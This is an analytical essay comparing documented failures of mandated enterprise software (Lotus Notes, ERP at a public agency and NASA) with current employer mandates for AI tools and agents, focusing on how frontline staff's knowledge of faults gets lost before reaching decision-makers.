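# What failed enterprise software rollouts predict about mandated AI agent deployment

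## Required software, required AI agents and the question of who notices a fault

An enterprise system is software that runs an organization's shared work, such as pay, purchasing or records. Staff usually cannot opt out of it, because it is only useful if everyone enters data in the same place. The best-known kind is enterprise resource planning, or ERP, which integrates finance, purchasing, stock, staff and similar functions in one system. When a storekeeper records a delivery in an ERP system, that entry can raise the stock count, clear the supplier's invoice for payment and change the month's accounts. This saves a lot of retyping, but an error in the entry also spreads to all of those places.

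Groupware is software for sharing documents, messages and discussions within a group. Lotus Notes was the leading example in the 1990s. An office can usually get by with telephones and memos instead, so installing groupware is much easier than getting people to use it as intended.

Organizations have required staff to use large software systems for more than thirty years, and researchers, auditors and inspectors have documented some of the rollouts that went badly. In many of those accounts, the people doing the work saw the fault well before the people who could have stopped the rollout understood it. Employers are now requiring staff to use AI, including AI agents, and we don't yet know how much of the older record applies.

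An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and it can change files, records or live systems as well as answer questions. Payroll systems already act on records and send out money without a person approving each payment, but they follow rules that somebody configured in advance, so the same input gives the same result every time. An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, so it can take different steps on the same files for two similar requests.

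A mandate is an enforced rule that staff must use a system. The bluntest way to enforce it is to remove the alternative by switching off the old system at go-live, the date on which the new one replaces it in real work. That seldom works for AI, because an employee can nearly always still write the email or the code by hand. Employers instead track use, sometimes against an adoption target (a level of use that management sets, as Amazon did for a coding agent), or count it in reviews, promotions and pay.

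How a mandate is enforced affects what leaders learn about faults. Once the old payroll system is off, a serious fault in the new one causes wrong pay, and somebody will eventually complain. If leaders enforce an AI mandate by counting usage, the count can rise whether or not the tool does the job. Counting also encourages employees to raise the number without doing what it is supposed to measure. Some employers have since withdrawn their AI mandates.

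### From a noticed fault to a stopped rollout

Frontline staff do the work the system affects and see its output first. For a fault in that output to be fixed, someone has to notice it, report it, be believed, and reach a person with the power to stop or change the rollout. Each of these steps can fail, as an invented example shows.

A chain of garden centres switches on a new stock system. Ines, who unloads deliveries at one branch, scans a carton of 24 seed trays, and the screen shows a stock of 1. The system therefore orders more trays, and it will do the same at every branch that scans cartons.

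Ines notices the fault because she is holding the carton and can see the number. If the depot had posted the delivery automatically, the first sign of trouble would have been a yard full of seed trays a month later.

Next she has to report the fault, but she has a shop to open, so she scans each carton 24 times instead. This is a workaround, a way of getting work done that departs from the system's prescribed use because that use fails or takes too long. It is sensible, but it hides the fault, because head office sees a branch with accurate stock and plenty of scanning. If the habit persists, the branch may scan whatever the software requires and run its real ordering from a notebook. This is called loose coupling, where staff meet the system's formal requirements but do their actual work separately from it.

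Ines might also keep quiet because when staff complained about the tills last year, nothing changed and the loudest of them got a reputation as a moaner. Organizational silence is a shared habit of not reporting problems to managers because speaking up seems useless or risky. A new hire at the branch would pick it up within weeks.

Suppose she does tell her manager about the fault. The manager has to report it to a regional director who has been praising the rollout, and writes that the branch has had some teething trouble with scanning. Researchers call this the mum effect, the tendency to withhold or soften bad news when reporting to a superior. The manager's report is not false, but if the director softens it further, head office will learn very little about the fault.

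Decision-makers may not believe a report even when it reaches them. Suppose the plain version, with the carton and the two numbers, reaches the head of the stock project. Forty complaints have come in that week, many from people who miss the old screens, and the project head treats this as one more. The deaf effect is the tendency of decision-makers to discount bad news that reaches them. It often comes with a user-error explanation, an official account that blames a failure on the user rather than on the system or its rollout. In this case, the official account would be that Ines needs retraining.

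Even a project head who believes her may be unable to do much. The finance director may have signed the contract and set the dates for the next thirty branches, while the project head can only log a ticket with the supplier. The rollout then continues until the finance director hears of the fault, even though several people in more junior roles already know what is wrong.

The deaf effect can look the same as good judgment at the time, so the project head doesn't deserve all the blame. Some of the forty complaints are about missing the old screens, and a manager who stopped for every complaint would never finish installing anything.

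### How common AI mandates are

Estimates of how many employers require AI differ about tenfold, depending on who is asked. In September 2025 the résumé site AIResumeBuilder.com polled 1,295 US business leaders and estimated that 58% of companies required AI use. CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* and IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* both covered the survey. CXM reported that 24% of companies required AI in all roles and 34% in specific positions, and that one in ten of the companies with a requirement admitted to firing people who refused.

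Workers' answers are very different. In the June 2026 poll of 918 employed US adults reported in Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), 4% said they had to use AI, and another 26% said leadership strongly encouraged it but did not require it. In Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), which covered 2,078 US workers, 6% were required to use it.

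Part of the gap arises because one figure is a share of companies and the other is a share of workers. A company with a thousand employees counts as having a mandate even if it requires only ten programmers to use AI. But this can't explain the whole gap. If a quarter of companies really required AI in every role, we would expect far more than 6% of workers to be required to use it, unless those companies are unusually small.

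Some staff may not know about the rule. *‘It basically underlies everything we do in HR’* (Dobson, 2026) covered a report that half of the companies adding AI requirements to non-technical roles never formally told their employees. The difference between "required" and "expected" also matters. In Omni Calculator's poll, 22% had official tools that their employer expected them to use, more than five times the share who reported a requirement. When asked how it felt when an employer expected them to use AI, only 38% replied that nobody expected it of them. A formal rule probably covers about one US worker in twenty, and a softer expectation covers many more. Where a manager also tracks use, an expectation can work as a mandate even if the employer doesn't call it one.

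Use is easier to measure. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, and its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. In the third quarter of 2025, those figures were 10%, 23% and 45%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use is now 44% in technology, 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in most other industries. About half of employees (49%) told Gallup that their organization had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so.

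Omni Calculator surveyed people from an online research platform, and 29% of them reported using AI daily, nearly twice Gallup's figure. The sample seems to lean toward people who already work with AI, so its 4% figure for required use is more likely too high than too low for the whole workforce.

Some large employers attach consequences to whether staff use AI. IT Brew reported that the consulting firm Accenture had linked AI use to eligibility for promotion, citing a leaked memo to senior staff. It is less clear whether Meta does the same. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta's review platform would track and evaluate developers on their AI use, but a Meta spokesperson replied that reviews rest on the "impact generated by these tools" and not on use.

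*Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) describes a similar mixture at the cybersecurity company Mimecast. Tim Seamans, its vice president of AI acceleration, said that Mimecast does not reward people for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them. But managers factor AI into performance reviews, and employees who do not adopt what Seamans calls an "AI-native mindset" would tend to get lower ratings. Custom AI agents also compile regular reports for managers on each employee's AI use. If an employee stopped using a tool because they found it unreliable, the report would presumably show the drop in use but not the reason for it.

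Bryan Ackermann, head of AI strategy and transformation at the consultancy Korn Ferry, sees "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense" behind all this, according to the firm's *Use AI on the Job—Or Else*. If Ackermann is right, many staff who find a fault in an AI tool will be reporting it to people who badly need the tool to work, which makes both the mum effect and the deaf effect more likely.

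### How much say staff have

Most of the people who would notice a fault had little say in choosing the software. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* draws on a survey of more than 18,000 working US adults. Only 12% reported a lot of influence over the adoption of new technology at work and 25% reported some, while 55% said they had less than they thought they should have. This view was more common among people whose employers use technology to monitor their work "a lot" (61%) than among those whose employers do not monitor them (45%).

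*The Worker Voice Gap* (Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan, 2026) found that the gap between the influence workers want and the influence they have tends to be wider at large employers, which are also the most likely to buy enterprise systems. Union members reported a wider gap on new technology than other workers did, partly because they wanted more say.

These figures don't directly measure whether workers' warnings are acted on. Whether workers had a say in choosing a payroll system may not determine whether anyone fixes the bugs they report after it goes live. But the figures make it plausible that many staff expect speaking up to be useless, which is one of the two components of organizational silence.

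Omni Calculator's poll measured hidden avoidance more directly. Of its respondents, 26% had avoided or refused AI for a work task without telling their manager or team, and 45% had done a task by hand although AI was available or their employer encouraged it. Some of this avoidance doesn't conceal a fault, since the most common reason people gave for limiting their AI use was pride in doing the work themselves (39%), ahead of distrust in its accuracy (33%). Among senior leaders, 40% had quietly avoided AI at least once, compared with roughly 20% of employees who manage nobody. So some executives who promote these tools also privately doubt them, or at least make exceptions for themselves, and their staff may never find out.

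### Required chatbots and required agents

The surveys give little detail about the kind of AI people must use. Omni Calculator listed ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Claude as examples of employer-approved tools, so someone required to draft letters with a chatbot and someone required to run a team of agents could give the same answer.

Faults are much easier to notice with a chatbot than with an agent. The person who asked a chatbot for text can read it before anything happens. Plenty of people will skim, but they always have the chance to catch a mistake. An agent may have changed a record before anyone looks, and the first person to meet the mistake may be a customer or a colleague in another department who doesn't know that an agent was involved. Roy Akerman, an identity-security executive at Silverfort, described the resulting puzzle to IT Brew: "Who did that? Me, the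 AI agents, the copilot?"

At least one employer already reviews its staff on agents specifically. McCann (2026) reported in *AI Not Optional* that Lendi Group, an Australian financial technology company, would assess employees in its July 2026 reviews on their AI use and on how well their agents perform. Agents at Lendi also calculate parental leave entitlements. Lendi's legal team used to review all marketing before publication. Now an automated system first checks it against branding and legal requirements, and the lawyers review it only when necessary.

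This is quicker, and it may well be just as accurate. But if the check wrongly passes an advertisement, the lawyer who would have spotted the problem never sees it, and the chain fails before its first step. The reviews could cause trouble at the next step, because when employees are rated partly on how well their agents perform, reporting an agent's mistake can hurt their own rating. Quietly correcting the output is safer for them. McCann gives no sign that this has happened at Lendi.

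### Four questions, and what "predict" can mean

The same four questions apply to every case below: who noticed the problem first, what they did about it, what leadership saw in the meantime, and what finally exposed the problem.

Most of these cases are on record because something went wrong, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts fail, and leaders ignored staff warnings in all 20. The failure rate among rollouts with ignored warnings also depends on how often leaders ignored warnings in the successes. If they did so in 60 of the 80 successes, then 80 rollouts had ignored warnings and 20 of those failed, a rate of 25%. If they did so in only 8 of the successes, the rate is 20 out of 28, or 71%. Someone who studies only the 20 failures cannot tell which rate is correct.

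Hindsight further distorts the record of failed projects. After a disaster, investigators search the emails for someone who saw it coming, and in a large organization they usually find one. Hardly anyone searches the emails of projects that went well, which may contain just as many warnings that turned out to be wrong. Public bodies are also overrepresented because their auditors publish their findings, while private firms can hide expensive mistakes in their accounts.

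Failed rollouts can show how warnings get lost, but they cannot give the odds that a mandated AI agent will go wrong or that leaders will miss a warning about one. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a workaround can keep a serious fault out of management's figures for months. If the same thing happens in a hospital and in a pay office, it probably does not depend on the quirks of either. If an employer tracks use but offers no way to report faults, then, the faults are likely to surface late and somewhere else. Testing that prediction requires comparison with rollouts that went well under similar conditions, and the literature has far fewer of those.

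## Lotus Notes at a consulting firm: installed everywhere, little used for its purpose

Wanda Orlikowski of MIT's Sloan School of Management studied Lotus Notes at two companies, making it one of the few systems with well-documented examples of both a failed and a successful rollout. Consultants at a firm she calls Alpha made little use of the features the firm had bought Notes for, while customer support staff at a software company she calls Zeta came to depend on Notes.

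Alpha had more than 10,000 employees and offices in hundreds of cities. Consultants in different offices often worked on similar client problems without sharing their solutions. Notes combined email with shared databases and discussion forums, so in principle a consultant could write up a solution once and colleagues anywhere could find it.

Orlikowski (1992), in *Learning from Notes*, studied the arrival of Notes in one large Alpha office from February to June 1991. She conducted 91 interviews of about an hour each, 59 with consultants and their administrators and 32 with the technologists who installed and supported the software. She interviewed a few people more than once, and also observed meetings, work sessions and training classes. Her fieldwork began before the installation, so she recorded what staff expected of Notes as well as what they did with it.

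### An office a week

Alpha's chief information officer (CIO) had bought a different email system only weeks before he saw Notes. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993), which draws on the same fieldwork, quotes him as saying, "I knew in an hour that it was a breakthrough product." The chairman approved the purchase, and no other principal (the firm's top rank) or manager took part in the decision.

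The CIO then made Notes the firm's communications standard and set out to "blast Notes through our organization as quickly as possible", without pilots or a long technical evaluation. He had a serious argument for speed. A shared database with three contributors is hardly worth searching, so a slow rollout can persuade people that the tool is useless before enough of them contribute. He believed the value of Notes was proportional to its number of users and that use would follow once enough people had it. But a shared database becomes more valuable when people write in it, and installing the software doesn't make them do that.

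The technologists had doubts early on. The CIO's talks to principals produced more requests than they could handle, and one technology manager said there was no way to tell the principals to wait. Another recalled "a lot of fear and trepidation" and many moments when the group wished it could give up. They kept installing Notes in an office a week, and most of them came to share the CIO's view of it. They chose to keep up that speed even though it meant they couldn't train people properly.

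Alpha put Notes on everyone's computer, but it didn't require consultants to share anything through it, and it left its criteria for pay and promotion unchanged. *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* (Palen and Grudin, 2017) calls this a high-level mandate to use Notes, which is too strong. The paper itself distinguishes deployment, which means making software available, from adoption, which means that individuals start using it. Alpha mandated deployment and left adoption to the consultants. One of them, who faced a deadline every week, told Orlikowski, "I won't learn it unless it's mandatory."

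### "It's big email"

Orlikowski traced the limited use to two causes, and the first was how people understood the software. She and Gash call this understanding a technological frame, meaning the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to make sense of a technology at work. A frame covers what the technology is, why the organization bought it and how people will use it from day to day. Colleagues who work closely together tend to share one. Trouble is likely when two groups hold very different frames for the same software, because each acts sensibly on its own understanding and frustrates the other. At Alpha, Orlikowski and Gash found the widest gap between technologists and users, and much smaller differences by rank.

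The technologists thought Notes would transform the firm, but many consultants had barely heard of it. A few weeks before the installation, one said they had read about the purchase in the *Wall Street Journal* and heard nothing more about it until Orlikowski's study. Another called it "big email". A third asked whether it was a new version of 1-2-3, the Lotus spreadsheet.

Training did little to correct this. Staff could work through a videotape and workbook or attend up to four hours of classes, which covered email, editing and browsing databases. Neither showed how consultants might use Notes together on a client's problem. The applications the technologists built mostly automated existing paperwork. One manager valued Notes because a secretary could push a button instead of making twenty copies of a memo.

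People have to notice a fault before they can get it fixed. A consultant who thinks Notes is an email program, and uses it to send email, has no reason to think anything is wrong. Only someone who knew why the firm had bought Notes and saw how consultants used it every day could see the failure. The technologists knew the purpose and the consultants knew the daily use, but few people knew both.

### Billable hours and promotion

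The second cause was the reward system, a problem the consultants understood very well. Alpha judged them largely on billable hours, the hours they could charge to clients. They couldn't bill time spent learning Notes, so they had to either record fewer billable hours or learn it in their own time. One consultant doubted that the firm would ever free up fifteen hours a year for each person to learn the software, and refused to use personal time for it, saying, "I have another life too." Another asked, "What would I charge it to?" He already read his mail on the train home because he couldn't bill the time.

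Consultants also had a career reason not to share their expertise. Alpha had an "up or out" career structure, in which they competed for a small number of promotions each year. A consultant who had spent years becoming the office expert on a subject could lose that advantage by writing down what they knew for rivals to read. One said of sharing their specialty with a colleague, "you'd get the credit not me".

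Some also feared being wrong in public. One worried that a stranger in Wichita might rely on a note with their name on it without calling to ask about the caveats. Alpha had no rules on the quality or confidentiality of material in the databases, or on who could read it. The CIO could set technical standards, but rules about liability and client information were outside his usual authority, and local office managers had not addressed them.

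Alpha's technologists, who didn't bill clients or face up-or-out careers, did use Notes to exchange technical expertise. Orlikowski takes this as support for the idea that rewards matter. The comparison is suggestive, but the technologists also understood Notes far better than the consultants did, so it can't separate the effect of rewards from the effect of understanding.

### What headquarters could count

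Orlikowski and Gash report that when the CIO was asked how he would judge the success of Notes, he cited 6,000 users, 100 servers and about 200 databases. One technology manager conceded that there was "no formal measurement" but thought 7,000 copies in two years was a very good result. Another pointed out that fax traffic had tripled within two days after the firm installed a fax gateway.

These figures may all have been accurate, but they are almost no evidence of whether consultants were sharing expertise. Email figures would have been even more misleading. The office had taken up email widely and enthusiastically, so a daily count of people who opened Notes would have been high even if they only read their messages. A count of AI queries has the same weakness. A better measure would have been how often consultants used something that a colleague in another office had posted. That is harder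 to collect, and nobody at headquarters seems to have tried.

Alpha's technologists talked about transforming client service but judged Notes by whether it worked. Orlikowski and Gash suggest they did so because the firm tended to assess them on whether the technology worked.

Orlikowski does not describe any consultant taking these objections to the CIO, although one mentioned that staff already complained about being unable to bill time spent on mail. The reasons for the low use came out because an outside researcher asked. Notes barely affected most consultants' work, and they could ignore it with little harm to themselves, so the term "organizational silence" doesn't quite fit.

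Orlikowski limits her findings to first impressions and early use by a sample of people in one office, and she expected that both might change. She also says she may have looked too early to see the experiments the CIO was counting on. He thought that people would "drift into new ways of doing things" if the technology was good enough. The rollout had already brought one benefit, networked computers and laser printers for most of the office. But Orlikowski and Gash cite research suggesting that people's first understanding of a technology settles quickly and is hard to change later. If so, it was risky to let consultants think of Notes as email for a year or two while waiting for better uses to develop.

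### The same software in a support department

Zeta had about 1,000 employees, and around 50 of them answered customers' technical questions by phone. *Evolving with Notes* (Orlikowski, 1995) starts its account with these specialists' existing database of past calls, which was slow to search and awkward to update. One manager said that about half of all calls were never recorded in it.

The department bought Notes in January 1992 to replace that database. A developer worked with one of the department's managers and several specialists to design a call-tracking system in Notes. One group of specialists tried it from July to September, and a second group joined from September to December. The division bought another 200 licenses only after both pilots had gone well.

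Orlikowski studied the department two years later, in the second half of 1994, through 37 interviews and observation of specialists at work. The specialists now logged each step they took on a call. The database had grown from about 4,000 records in December 1992 to 35,000 in December 1994. Estimates of how many calls specialists could resolve just by searching it ranged from 35% to 75%. Managers had added the quality of these logs to performance reviews, so time spent writing in Notes counted as part of the job.

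Much of what followed was unplanned. Specialists began to browse one another's open calls and offer help without being asked. Managers built on this by pairing junior specialists, who took the calls, with senior ones, who were supposed to receive the hard calls. This partly failed because many juniors kept difficult calls, either to learn or to avoid burdening a colleague. Senior specialists noticed that the right calls weren't reaching them. Managers then appointed an experienced specialist in each group to watch the incoming calls and reassign them when necessary.

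At Zeta, the people who noticed a fault and the people who could fix it saw the same records. Managers could open the record of a call and read what had happened to it, so they learned far more than they would have from a count of logins.

Whether staff had a choice does not explain the difference between the two companies. Chauhan and Bontis (2001) note in *Organizational Learning Via Groupware* that Zeta's specialists needed the system to do their jobs and had no substitute for it. Zeta was therefore closer to a real mandate than Alpha. They distinguish groupware that management pushes onto staff from groupware adopted to meet an existing need, and they expected the second kind to do better. Zeta had elements of both.

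Their own evidence is thin, consisting of four interviews at one information company and a review of four published cases, including Zeta. They call the results neither representative nor conclusive. In an echo of Alpha, the interviews describe a manager in charge of a new problem-tracking system who was concentrating on getting it onto people's computers and planned to specify later how they should use it.

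The comparison between Alpha and Zeta has weaknesses. Zeta's specialists were a small, cooperative group, mostly with technical degrees, and Notes had been in use there for two years when Orlikowski arrived. Any of these could explain part of the difference. The department also didn't formally measure productivity. One manager thought staff were closing calls faster but had no figures from before Notes to compare. Another said monthly calls had almost doubled in a year, though the number of staff had not, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much of the gain came from the software.

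Zeta had problems too. Some specialists felt that managers had them "under the microscope", and several said they were careful about what they wrote because other people might read it later. When the server that held the searchable records failed for two days, some newer staff hardly knew how to work without it.

The most useful comparison may be within Zeta, which extended Notes to its software developers so that they and the support staff could track bugs together. The developers resisted. They understood databases very well, so ignorance can't have been the reason. Some had technical objections, since their old system was better at unusual searches and at statistics. But they also had releases to finish, and they felt bug tracking was outside "the real work". Alpha's consultants had said much the same about Notes and client work. This suggests that better training alone would not have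 rescued the Alpha rollout.

### Who does the work and who benefits

*Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) had already described this kind of failure. CSCW, or computer-supported cooperative work, is the research field that studies groupware. Grudin's main example is automatic meeting scheduling. A manager names the people who should attend, and the software searches their electronic calendars for a free hour. This saves the manager time, but it works only if everyone keeps an electronic calendar. That is extra work for the subordinates, most of whom would not otherwise keep one.

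Grudin argues that managers approve such software because they judge it by intuition. They see how useful it would be to someone like themselves but overlook the work it requires of others. Testing rarely corrects the mistake, because an hour in a laboratory reveals little about how a group will behave over several weeks.

The argument fits Alpha closely. A consultant who wrote up a solution lost billable time and perhaps an advantage over rivals, while the firm and a stranger in another office benefited. At Zeta, the specialists who wrote the records also searched them. One specialist found a record of an earlier call that matched her problem exactly, was annoyed at how little it said, and then discovered that she had written it. Other specialists retold the story as a lesson in keeping good records.

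Meeting schedulers eventually caught on. Palen and Grudin studied shared calendars at Microsoft and Sun Microsystems in the mid-1990s, using 17 interviews and a survey sent to about 3,000 people at each company. They estimate that at least 75% of employees used the calendars, and they found no high-level mandate to do so. The newer software was useful even to people who rarely called meetings. At Microsoft, 93% of developers considered the automatic reminders important. Once enough people kept calendars for their own reasons, they began to press others to join in. About 70% of Microsoft respondents said that pressure came from colleagues, while 25% said it came from management.

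Both companies had developed the calendars they were using, and the researchers chose these companies because use was already widespread. The 75% figure is also based on respondents' estimates of how many of their coworkers used the software. So the study is good evidence that groupware can spread without compulsion, but not of how often it does.

The alternative is to compel people to do the extra work. Grudin doubted that this would succeed for most groupware, because an organization may rearrange jobs around an expensive system but seldom does so for one more application. He also relates an anecdote from a personal contact about a project management system that monitored its own use. When an employee reported a priority problem, the system began sending automatic requests for progress reports, to be forwarded to the chief executive. Staff soon stopped reporting priority problems. The system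 detected that they were no longer using it and alerted the administrator, who complained. The employees then wrote programs that periodically opened files and changed their dates, so that the system appeared to be in use. The organization eventually withdrew it.

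## ERP at a government agency and at NASA: required use and the workarounds behind it

Alpha's consultants could ignore most of Notes and still bill their clients. An ERP system is much harder to ignore, because once it goes live it may be the only way to order supplies or pay for them. Some organizations want ERP partly for this reason, because they expect people to change how they work when the software leaves them little choice.

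Boudreau and Robey (2005), in *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, studied an ERP system at a large government agency after it went live. Staff at first avoided the system as much as they could ("inertia"), then later worked around its constraints in ways nobody had planned ("reinvention").

*A Learning-Based Model of Quality of Use* (Boudreau and Seligman, 2003) describes what this looked like from day to day at PubOrg, a public body in the southeastern United States with about 3,000 employees. It is probably the same organization, although one paper calls it large and the other medium-sized. Boudreau followed PubOrg for fifteen months in 1999 and 2000, attending 30 meetings and training sessions and taking a two-week course in the software. The study also includes 74 interviews with 65 people, from the clerks who entered purchase requests to the project's champions.

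### Paper forms behind a computer system

PubOrg installed the finance modules of its ERP package on time and on budget, so the project counted as a success. Yet most staff struggled at first with even the simplest functions, and many still found the system hard after months of regular use.

Some employees avoided typing anything into the system. To buy something, they filled in the paper form for that kind of transaction, collected the signatures and sent it to the Finance and Administration department, where staff presumably entered it. A manager who checked the system would then have seen an ordinary purchase, with no sign that the person who wanted it was still working on paper.

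Finance staff generally needed a transaction number to look anything up, and employees who avoided the system by using the paper form didn't have one. Most of those who entered their own requests couldn't track them afterwards. One described ordering something that never arrived and not knowing whether they had entered it wrongly, a colleague later in the process was having trouble, or the system had failed. An employee in that position can't report a fault because they can't tell whether there is one.

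PubOrg had offered training a month before go-live and again a month after. Attendance was voluntary, and only a minority came. Some stayed away because they expected a standard package to be easy and thought they could pick it up on the job. Others had heard that the system was full of bugs and saw no point in learning it until somebody fixed it.

The project leaders were puzzled that some employees used the system so much better than others. One said of the weaker users, "They don't know how to use it... they don't understand it." This user-error explanation was largely right. Boudreau and Seligman also conclude that good and poor users differed mainly in how much they had learned. But the explanation didn't account for the employees who were avoiding the training because of what they had heard about the software, and offering them more classes would not have helped much.

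Many people ended up learning the system informally. *Enacting Integrated Information Technology* (Robey, 2003), a seminar summary of the agency study, describes the formal training as ineffective and says that improvised learning made up for it. At PubOrg, users who worked out how to do something useful soon told their colleagues, and one user called the result "folk knowledge". Boudreau and Robey found that project leaders, peers and "power users" (more expert staff) all encouraged this learning. The people who taught their colleagues to use the system could also teach them workarounds.

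### An extra line on a purchase order

Some of PubOrg's staff came to like the new system. They could enter and find information themselves, and they no longer needed the private records they had kept because the old system was out of date. They also knew the new system well enough to notice its limits.

One limit was that staff couldn't raise the amount on an existing purchase order line when something cost more than expected. A PubOrg employee explained that if they did, something would go wrong and the disbursements office would be unable to pay. Staff instead added a new line with a description like "increase this order by so many dollars", which corrected the total and allowed the office to pay the supplier.

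Management's record then contained a completed order for the right amount, and neither the supplier nor the department had reason to complain. The fault remained, but its only trace was an odd line of text that looked like a purchased item. Anyone who later went through the purchases line by line would have to know about the workaround to count them correctly.

Staff also recorded credit card payments in a field meant for a "statistical code" and set up several records for one supplier with several locations. When a description was too long for its line, they continued it in the comments at the top of the order. These workarounds let people finish their tasks, but an analyst who totalled spending by supplier record, for example, could easily underestimate how much PubOrg was spending with one firm.

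Like Ines's repeated scanning at the garden centre, these workarounds corrected the output but hid the fault. They also gave staff less reason to report it, as later happened with the US Veterans Affairs health record. The fault then stays in the system until someone who doesn't know the workaround encounters it.

Organizations often install ERP to gain control over their data and operations, but workarounds can also weaken management's control over what staff do. Ignatiadis and Nandhakumar (2009), in *The Effect of ERP System Workarounds on Organizational Control*, argue from a case study that users can reduce that control when they bypass the checks built into the system. In a hypothetical example, a system requires a second signature on any order above $5,000, so a buyer in a hurry splits an $8,000 order into two of $4,000. Both go through without the second signature, and neither appears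 in the monthly report of large orders. A manager could reasonably believe the check is working because it is still switched on.

When the real information moves elsewhere, Singh points out in *Emergence and Consequences of Drift in Organizational Information Systems*, an organization pays for both the official application and the unofficial systems that staff use instead. Decisions may also get worse, because nobody can be sure where a figure came from.

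It is unclear how common these workarounds are. In *Workarounds in enterprise systems* (University of Sheffield, 2023), Martin White lists eleven studies, most based on fewer than 50 interviews. He notes that researchers found workarounds in all of these small samples and suggests that workarounds may be endemic. That is plausible, but researchers who study workarounds probably choose places that have them. White also observes that researchers hardly ever interview employees further down the chain, so we know much more about why people invent workarounds than about the trouble they cause for others.

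### What compulsory use can tell a manager

Researchers commonly measure use by the time people spend on a system, how much they rely on it and how many of its functions they use. Boudreau and Seligman found that usage at PubOrg was high on all three. Even the weaker users spent many hours a week on the system, often indirectly, and depended on it for everything from travel authorizations to petty cash. Boudreau and Seligman say an observer relying on these measures would have believed that staff were using the system successfully.

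Usage is good evidence that a system is good only when people have a choice. Suppose 80% of staff would choose to use a system if it were good, and 20% if it were bad. Seeing a randomly chosen employee use it then raises the odds that it is good by a factor of four. If the employer removes the alternative, so that 98% would use a good system and 96% a bad one, the same observation raises the odds by only about 2%. These figures are invented, but any effective mandate weakens the evidence in this way, because its purpose is to make people use the system whether or not they like it.

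The standard models of technology acceptance use people's beliefs about a system, such as how useful and easy to use it seems, to predict whether they intend to use it. That intention means little if they have to use it anyway. In *The Acceptance of Workplace Users for a New IT with Mandatory Use*, Huang and Hsu (2009) studied an ERP system that staff had to use, so they defined acceptance as the intention to learn the system. They examined how workload pressure, ease of use and usefulness might affect the intention to learn.

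Willingness to learn is more informative than login counts, since an employer can more easily make people open a program than make them curious about it. At PubOrg, though, some people skipped training because they expected the system to be easy. Low willingness to learn can mean that staff distrust the software or are overconfident about it, and a manager would need to ask them which.

Boudreau and Seligman propose measuring quality of use, a person's ability to use the right features correctly in the right circumstances. This is much closer to what an employer wants to know, but it is more expensive to measure because somebody has to watch people work or check what they can do. As a simple version, an employer could ask a sample of staff to look up in the system whether their last order had been approved. Many of PubOrg's employees would have failed, however many hours they spent on the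 system.

### NASA's two sets of books

NASA had good reasons to want a single system. Route Fifty's *System gives space agency an IT backbone* (2002) reported that one of its ten centers had 50 separate accounting systems. Another system gave figures that were accurate but six weeks old. Michael Mann, who directed the new Integrated Financial Management Program, said that NASA had begun the work on its own initiative rather than at Congress's demand. Mann had previously been deputy director of the space shuttle program, so he knew how NASA's technical programs worked.

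In April 2003 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the core financial module of NASA's ERP system, the part that kept the accounts. GAO found that NASA had put off dealing with the requirements of program managers and cost estimators. The program managers told the auditors that they would continue to rely on other means to get the data they needed to manage programs such as the International Space Station.

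This was the obvious choice for a program manager, who needs cost data to run part of the station and can't get it from the new module in the form the work requires. The manager therefore collects it another way. Payments still go through the official module, so headquarters sees all ten centers moving to one accounting system, and GAO expected the module to eliminate the old incompatible ones. But the figures that guide decisions on the station would be kept elsewhere, and headquarters could not learn much about them from the module.

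A year later, Route Fifty's *NASA systems* (2004) covered a House committee hearing at which Gregory Kutz of GAO said that NASA would continue to have two sets of books. By then the project's estimated cost was $982.7 million, which was $121.8 million over the earlier estimate. Witnesses also said that NASA's mistakes had caused it to lose track of $2 billion in its Treasury account. This suggests that the official books were not a good alternative to the program managers' private records. There is no reason to blame those records for the $2 billion problem.

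GAO testified in 2004 that NASA's clean audits in the late 1990s, before the new system arrived, had masked serious problems with the agency's financial management. A program manager who remembered this might have had some reason to keep separate figures.

*Berente and Yoo (2012), in *Institutional Contradictions and Loose Coupling** offer a deeper explanation.

A study of NASA in the months right after go-live describes the agency as having several "institutional logics", or shared ideas about what good work is and who should decide how to do it. The ERP system brought the logic of managerial rationalism, roughly the idea that an organization runs best on standard processes and common data. Some of NASA's other logics were consistent with this one and some contradicted it, depending on the situation. Where they conflicted, staff resorted to loose coupling, which let them satisfy both sets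 of demands.

Berente and Yoo distinguish temporal, material, procedural and interpretive forms of loose coupling, meaning gaps between the official system and the daily work. An invented engineer can roughly illustrate each form, and in every case headquarters would receive a tidy record. She arranges for a part on Monday but enters the request on Friday, so the system's dates don't match the work (temporal). She tracks the budget in her own spreadsheet (material). She asks an administrator to handle the official steps while she follows her team's usual ones (procedural). She marks a task "complete" when her team takes that to mean "complete enough to release the money" (interpretive).

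Some of NASA's formal requirements may have been partly about showing obedience. *Dressage, control, and enterprise systems* (Berente, Gal and Yoo, 2010) examines Full Cost, an accounting program that NASA introduced through the ERP system in 2004. The paper borrows the philosopher Michel Foucault's term "dressage" for control that works by having people demonstrate compliance, and suggests that some elements of the program were geared toward satisfying disciplinary requirements. If so, complete entries were weaker evidence than they seemed that anyone was using the system to manage costs.

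*Alignment or Drift?* (Berente, Yoo and Lyytinen, 2008) gives a more favorable account of NASA's ERP system, covering the four years after go-live. When another system or a person stood between the staff and the ERP system, the two sides tended to adapt to each other and could settle into an arrangement that benefited both the organization and its staff. When the gap between staff and system was a matter of interpretation, practice drifted, which gave people flexibility but could make the system's data less meaningful.

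This difference makes sense because a workaround that relies on a spreadsheet or an administrator is visible, so someone can compare it with the official record and correct one or the other. If two teams mean different things by the same entry, there may be nothing to compare.

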